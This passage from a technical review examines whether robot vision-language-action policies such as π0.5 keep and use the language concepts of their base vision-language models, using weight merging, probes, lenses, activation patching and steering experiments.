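Each component adds a change of size σ_k along one pair of directions, u_k and v_k. A coefficient α_k of 1 keeps the change, and 0 returns that component to PaliGemma's weights. Aissi and colleagues trained only these coefficients, about 380,000 of them, using PaliGemma's captions of LIBERO scenes and the original policy's own actions. The policies and the merged models scored as follows (ROUGE-L measures overlap with reference captions, and VQAv2 is a set of questions about photographs):

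| Model | VQAv2 | Captions (ROUGE-L) | Average success on three LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 33.6 | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 1.2 | 80% |
| π0-FAST merged | 28.9% | 18.6 | 71% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 9.4 | 91% |
| π0.5 merged | 48.7% | 29.5 | 90% |
| Plain average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST | 21.7% | 8.3 | 0% |

PaliGemma's score provides a baseline that the earlier question-answering results for π0.5 lacked. At least on these questions, π0.5 had lost an ability that its VLM had. Both policies could do LIBERO tasks well, so some of the loss may have come from fine-tuning on LIBERO data rather than from the general robot training.

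The recovery doesn't show that the concepts were still in the policy. In the merged π0.5, the coefficients were zero for the 200 largest changes in each matrix, which restored PaliGemma's weights in place of those changes. The recovery could therefore have happened even if no trace of the concepts was left in the policy.

The merging shows that one set of weights can both act and answer questions. The merged π0.5 performed almost as well on LIBERO without the largest changes from robot training, so much of the damage to language was unnecessary for those tasks. It also kept many of the smaller changes, with coefficients of up to about 0.8, so these must do little harm to language.

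Aissi and colleagues go further and conclude that language depends on a small number of dominant directions, because captions were already good when they kept only the 16 largest changes in each matrix and chose coefficients for those. But that test also resets every other component to PaliGemma. The resulting model failed every LIBERO task, and since it is nearly PaliGemma, its good captions are not surprising.

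π0-FAST recovered less, perhaps because it produces words and actions through the same output layer, as Aissi and colleagues suggest. In π0.5, the two outputs are more separate. With one policy of each kind, this is only a possible explanation.

The captions from the unmerged π0.5 are more direct evidence of what survived. Some were a single repeated word, such as "Wood", and others were fragments, such as "Kitchen pan". Aissi and colleagues describe several of these captions as relevant to the scene. The policy's own weights could therefore still sometimes produce a fitting word for an image, even though they no longer produced sentences.

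A different combination of the two models would test the hidden states better. Researchers could run the policy up to layer 10, pass its states to the VLM's remaining layers and ask what object is in the picture. The VLM's layers could name the bowl only if the policy's first ten layers had preserved the information needed. If the answer were wrong, fitting a linear map from the policy's states to the VLM's layers would show whether only the format had changed, though that map would need the same controls as a probe.

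### What would count as erasure

Taken literally, erasure means that no readout of any kind can tell a bowl from a plate. That is almost impossible to prove, and it is unlikely at image positions, where visual details tend to persist unless a later layer cancels them. Krojer and colleagues found that image states changed very little from layer to layer in the VLMs they trained.

A more useful definition depends on the readout. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* treats a concept as present for a given class of readouts if the best one in that class has an average error below a chosen limit. Robot training would then have erased "bowl" for linear readouts if a linear probe could find bowls in new scenes before training but not afterwards. A strong case would need all of the following results:

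1. On the same frames, the base VLM's states pass every test that the policy's states fail.
2. In the policy, "bowl" ranks no higher than a control word, even with action tokens removed and with either unembedding matrix.
3. The Jacobian lens and LatentLens also fail when researchers compute them on the policy itself.
4. A new linear probe trained on the policy's states performs at chance in new scenes, at every layer and at the patches around the bowl as well as on it.
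5. The same kind of probe still finds other properties in the policy, such as colour.
6. The failure also occurs with plain caption prompts and with tasks that the robot can't do without recognising the bowl.

The last condition matters because a model may not compute a concept that it doesn't need. Ni and Zou saw this when they told language models which answer to give. In three of the four models, the Jacobian-lens score for the unstated name fell to 0.04 or less, from between 0.48 and 0.79 when the same models answered alone. They conclude that a near-zero reading is not evidence that a model has abandoned the underlying fact. A policy that can recognise a LIBERO task from the layout of the table may likewise not need to identify the bowl.

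If the lenses fail but the new probe succeeds, the concept has probably moved. If the probe succeeds but needs ten times as many labelled examples as it did on the base VLM, the concept has become harder to read without disappearing. None of the robot studies discussed here reports the full pattern for erasure. Weather and public-information signs are good concepts to test for erasure because OpenVLA had trouble with them. Colour can serve as the comparison because OpenVLA matched its VLM on it.

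## If the words remain, does the policy use them?

A policy's hidden state can decode to "milk" while the arm reaches for the ketchup. If the instruction asks for the milk, the decoded word matches the instruction but doesn't influence which object the robot picks up. To find out whether a policy uses a word, researchers have to change the instruction or the hidden state and see what the robot does. Several studies from 2026 did this, and their results differ between object names and words for movement.

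### Why an unused word can stay readable

A decoded word may be left over from the VLM's original training. Robot training barely changes weights that don't affect its loss, so a patch state can still decode to "bowl" even if nothing later in the policy uses that direction. For example, nothing in π0 uses the backbone's final states, so a word in those states can't affect the robot's actions from there.

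A readable word may also be a copy of the instruction. If the instruction contains "milk", the word would be readable in the early states at its own position even if the network did not use it, and in π0.5 it could also be copied to the image patches.

The word may instead be associated with the scene. If the milk was the target in every demonstration with a certain table layout, a state that identifies the layout may also decode to "milk". Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5's states at the instruction positions clustered by the named object before fine-tuning on LIBERO, but by scene in the middle layers afterwards. They also split these states into 12 components. In every layer they analysed from layer 2 onward, fine-tuning tied all 12 more closely to the scene and less closely to the named object.

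Changing only the hidden state, from "ketchup" to "milk", would test whether the policy uses the word. The arm would go to the milk if the word is part of the decision, but still go to the ketchup if the word is only a leftover or a copy. An arm that freezes or misses isn't evidence that the policy uses the word, because almost any damage to the network could cause that.

### Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

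The simplest intervention is on the instruction itself, as when Jiang and colleagues swapped the target's name for that of another object in the same scene. Their four policies were π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA policy with a separate action network, along with two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict video. The table shows how often each policy made a clear attempt at an object and how often it completed the task with it:

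| Setting | Policy | Tried for the original object | Tried for the newly named object | Completed with the original object | Completed with the newly named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
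| Real robot, six scenes | π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| Real robot, six scenes | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

The real-robot results rule out a quirk of the simulator as the explanation. The policies usually finished the old task in these tests, so the new instruction had not simply confused them.

In another condition, the researchers replaced object names with random nouns such as "tiger" or "umbrella", and π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replacement covered only names on a list of 45, which includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". It therefore seems to have left the target's name in place in half of the ten tasks.

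#### What the probes recovered

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether the new target's name was still present in the hidden states of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They averaged the hidden states over the instruction positions and trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the object named in the current instruction. LIBERO-Object had 60 combinations of scene and target, and the real robot had 36. On held-out combinations, accuracy was essentially perfect for the target and close to perfect for the scene, both before and after fine-tuning.

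The held-out test guards against overfitting, and the comparison with the earlier checkpoint shows that fine-tuning did not remove the name. The study reports no run with shuffled labels. A bigger problem is that the instructions differ only in the target's name, so a probe could probably do as well on the input embeddings, before the network has processed anything. The result shows that the policy keeps the word it received, but not that it connects the word to an object in the image. Running the same probe on the action expert's states would show whether the name reaches the part that produces the movement.

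The researchers also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action expert's attention output. Instruction positions supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, and 9.7% on the real robot. These shares aren't enough to tell whether the policy uses the words, because a large contribution might have nothing to do with the target. The attention-blocking experiments in VLA-Trace also suggest that much of the instruction reaches π0.5's actions through the image positions, which this measure counts as visual input.

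### The action lens

The action lens, from the same study, reads the states that the logit lens can't. Like π0, π0.5 refines noise into a movement in ten steps, and its action expert has 18 layers. For the action states h after layer ℓ of step s, the lens computes

```
Â(s, ℓ) = X_s + Δ_s · R_s( h(s, ℓ) )

D(s, ℓ) = average of ( Â_new − Â_original )²
```

X_s is the partly refined movement at the start of the step, R_s is the policy's own output layer, and Δ_s is the size of the update. So Â is the movement the policy would have after this step if the remaining layers did nothing. D compares Â with the movement under the original instruction, averaging over all the numbers that describe the movement.

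Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful LIBERO-Object run per policy. At every point where the policy had planned a new movement, they reran the policy with different instructions but the same images, robot state and initial noise. Instructions naming objects outside the scene changed the provisional movements least, those naming other visible objects changed them more, and random sentences generally changed them most.

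The action lens shows that changing the word shifts the movement, and at which layers. A word readout could not have shown this, because it might give "milk" at the instruction position whether or not the action expert reacts to the word. The differences also tend to grow in later refinement steps, but some of that growth is automatic. Each instruction has its own X_s after the first step, so an early difference carries over into every later reading.

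However, D measures only the size of the change in movement, not its direction. Suppose the original movement is 4 cm to the right, towards the ketchup, and a full switch to the milk would be 4 cm to the left. If we write rightward movement first and forward movement second, these are (4, 0) and (−4, 0). Under the new instruction, one policy's provisional movement is (2, 0) and another's is (4, 2). D is 2 in both cases, but only the first policy's movement has shifted towards the one for the milk. The second policy still moves 4 cm to the right, towards the ketchup, but also 2 cm forward.

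Even a shift in the right direction would only show that the instruction as a whole affects the movement. The action lens reads hidden states without changing them, so it can't show which state the effect depends on. One run per policy is also too few to tell how typical the pattern is.

### Empty instructions and transplanted states

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* tested how much five VLAs depend on language by giving them an empty instruction:

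| Policy | LIBERO-Object: correct instruction | Empty | LIBERO-Goal: correct instruction | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

As expected, the policies need language much more on LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share one scene. But a drop in success doesn't show that a policy understood the missing words. SmolVLA also failed all 12 runs with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt, so it may simply break down on unfamiliar text. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Linear probes could still distinguish the types of prompt with over 99% accuracy.

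The study also reports that changing the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's arm ended up (p = 0.25 on LIBERO-Object). But the arm's final position is a poor test of which object it picked up, because every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket.

#### Replaying one task during another

The researchers next recorded π0.5's action-expert states at layers 16 and 17 (counting from 0) during one task, then used them to replace the states at those layers at every step of another task. In 1,968 runs, the second task succeeded 2.6% of the time, and the movements were closer to those of the first task in 99.6% of cases. When the researchers used random vectors of the same length instead, the movements were closer to those of the first task in 45.5% of 200 runs, about what chance would give.

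On a real UR10e arm, the transplanted states made the robot perform the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random vectors did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers moved the recorded object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to absolute coordinates.

That conclusion needs better evidence. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so overwriting its states at every action position leaves only the output layer to run, and that layer has no access to the scene. According to the paper's appendix, the transplant reproduces the recorded action exactly when the recorded noise is also used. An arm that replays old movements will go to the old location regardless of how the policy normally finds objects. Li's orange juice experiment, in which π0 went to where the wine bottle used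 to be, is more convincing because the policy could still react to the image.

Results for the other policies also depend on how they are scored. The 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 leaves out near ties, and a different measure that counts them gives 6.7%.

#### Restoring a missing goal

A second experiment changed the backbone instead, which makes it more relevant to words. The researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added one direction to π0.5's states at the instruction positions after an early layer. The direction was the average difference between the states under the true instruction and under the filler. Out of 150 runs on ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, the number that completed the intended task was:

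| Condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 |
| Filler plus a random direction of equal length | 6 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 |

This is good evidence that π0.5 uses something in these states to choose its task. The edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13 in an earlier trial, so the policy seems to read the instruction in its early layers. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT.

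The direction represents a whole instruction, though, and the researchers computed and tested it in the same scene, so it could contain the meaning of "wine bottle" or the bottle's location. They also note that it supplies a goal where there was none, which is easier than overriding an instruction that names something else.

### Which kinds of words matter?

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared different kinds of words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO-Long demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways. They used synonyms, broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("right" for "left"), names of objects not in the scene, or no text at all. They then restored the original attention output at one layer of the action expert at a time and measured

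```
effect = error after restoring the original state − error with the changed instruction
```

The error is the flow-matching loss against the recorded demonstration. Measuring each layer's effect on this error requires a separate run, so they first estimated the effects from gradients, a shortcut called attribution patching.

Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both policies. Names of absent objects had little effect, about the same as synonyms in GR00T N1.7. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while the opposite was true of GR00T N1.7.

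The estimates are reliable only for GR00T N1.7, where their correlation with the exact effects was 0.95, compared with 0.09 for π0.5. At four layers of π0.5, the estimate for reversed directions was close to zero, while the exact effect was between about −0.05 and −0.35. By the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original state brought the prediction closer to the demonstration, as we would expect if that state carries the correct direction.

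CKA would have missed some of these effects, because a small change in the hidden states can matter a lot. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest estimated effects but barely changed the CKA similarity score.

Wulff and Cangelosi scored every predicted movement against the original demonstration and never ran the robot. If "left" becomes "right" in the instruction and the policy correctly turns right, its error goes up, just as it would if the new word had only disrupted the prediction. The study therefore shows that direction words affect the predicted movement, but not that the policy follows them.

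### When the noun does choose the object

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives the best evidence that a policy can use an object's name. It tested π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot on scenes with two objects, where the instruction could ask for either one. The researchers copied hidden states from a donor run into another run and measured how far the planned path moved towards the other object:

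```
E = ⟨ τ_patch − τ_original , τ_ref − τ_original ⟩ / ‖ τ_ref − τ_original ‖²
```

Here τ is the planned path as a list of positions, and τ_ref is the policy's path when the instruction asks for the other object. In the earlier ketchup and milk example, E is 0.25 for the movement (2, 0) and 0 for (4, 2), so it distinguishes the two cases that D could not.

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. The researchers used three donors, and what the copied state contains determines whether the arm should switch to the banana:

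| The copied state contains | Donor asks for the banana, positions swapped | Donor asks for the banana, same positions | Donor asks for the apple, positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested object | Switches | Switches | Stays |
| The target's location | Stays | Switches | Switches |
| The layout of the scene | Switches | Stays | Switches |

The first donor is the most useful for testing the noun because its banana is on the left, where the apple is in the other run. If the copied states held only a location, the arm would still go left. Copying the early states at the noun's position instead moved the path to the right, towards the banana. In all three policies, these states could change which object the arm chose, so they contained more than a location.

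The effect at the noun's position faded in deeper layers, where states at other text positions carried the target's location instead. In π0.5, some image positions did too. The action expert got most of its useful information from a band of one to three layers in the middle or later part of the backbone. Swapping everything it read in that band had almost no effect when the requested object and the layout changed but the target's location stayed the same (|E| ≤ 0.022), so the backbone had already converted the word "banana" into a target location by then.

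As a check, the researchers let π0.5's expert read only layers 14 to 16. The restricted policy succeeded in 67 of 100 real-robot trials, compared with 64 for the full policy.

Whether the policy uses a word read with the logit lens therefore depends on the layer as well as the word. "Banana" might be readable at the noun's position throughout the backbone but affect the policy's choice only in early layers. A clear reading in a late layer could then be left over from a choice the policy has already made.

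These results don't contradict Jiang and colleagues' findings. E compares a patch's effect with the policy's own response to a new instruction, so it is not very informative about a policy that ignores the new name, and E = 1 doesn't guarantee that the arm reaches the right object. The experiment also covered only 13 pairs of objects and the first moment of each run. Together, the studies suggest that π0.5 can use a noun to determine a location, but that the scene can override this process.

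### Why movement words may work when object names don't

Training explains part of the difference. If each scene in the robot data always has the same target, then

```
p(action | scene, instruction) = p(action | scene)
```

and a policy can reach the lowest possible loss without using the object's name. A policy that learned to use it during earlier training has no reason to keep doing so. Height and speed were different in Häon and colleagues' robot data, which included a range of movements that neither the prompt nor the task fixed. Direction words can also settle something that the scene leaves open, such as which of two plates to use.

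Movement words are also simpler to act on. A change in the hidden states can slow an arm in any scene just by shrinking the output. But to use "banana", the policy has to match the word to part of the image and work out where that part is in the room, and an edit made after this step is too late to affect it. That might explain why amplifying colour words in π0.5 worked no better than amplifying random vectors, if the chosen vectors were mainly in late layers.

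Steering towards an object can still succeed. Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 to pick the banana over the fork every time. But the unsteered policy had no clear preference between the two, which made its choice easier to change than the strong preferences in LIBERO-Object.

### A minimum test for use

To claim that a policy uses "milk" to choose its target, researchers should change the representation of that word, predict the result in advance, and compare it with random changes of the same size. For a state h at chosen positions and layers, the edits are

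```
d        =  average h with "milk"  −  average h with "ketchup"
concept:    h ← h + c · d
random:     h ← h + c · ‖d‖ · r        (r is a random vector of length 1)
```

The test has four requirements:

1. Compute d from several layouts, with the milk in different places, so that it doesn't simply encode a location. Choose the layers and the strength c on separate scenes.
2. Start with an instruction that names the ketchup, and predict that the arm will go to the milk wherever it now stands.
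3. Repeat the test with several random directions and with the direction for an unrelated object.
4. Let the robot carry out the movements, and count which object it reaches for as well as whether it completes the task.

The random directions need to be the same length as d because policies can be very fragile. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's layer-16 states with reconstructions that preserved 99.9% of their variation, and success on LIBERO fell from 68% to zero. A drop in success after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed anything meaningful. The same kind of replacement did almost no harm in π0.5's backbone, so the controls have to be run on the policy being tested.

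With 50 runs for the concept and 50 for the random directions, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance.

A claim about the logit lens needs one more comparison, because d may contain much more than the word the lens shows. Researchers could split d into two parts, one along the difference between the unembedding rows for "milk" and "ketchup" and the other containing the remainder, then scale both to the same length and test each separately. If the first part redirects the arm, the policy uses the direction that makes the word readable. If only the remainder does, the policy uses the concept in a form that this difference doesn't capture, and "milk" could disappear from the readings without changing what the robot does. None of the robot studies discussed here made this comparison.
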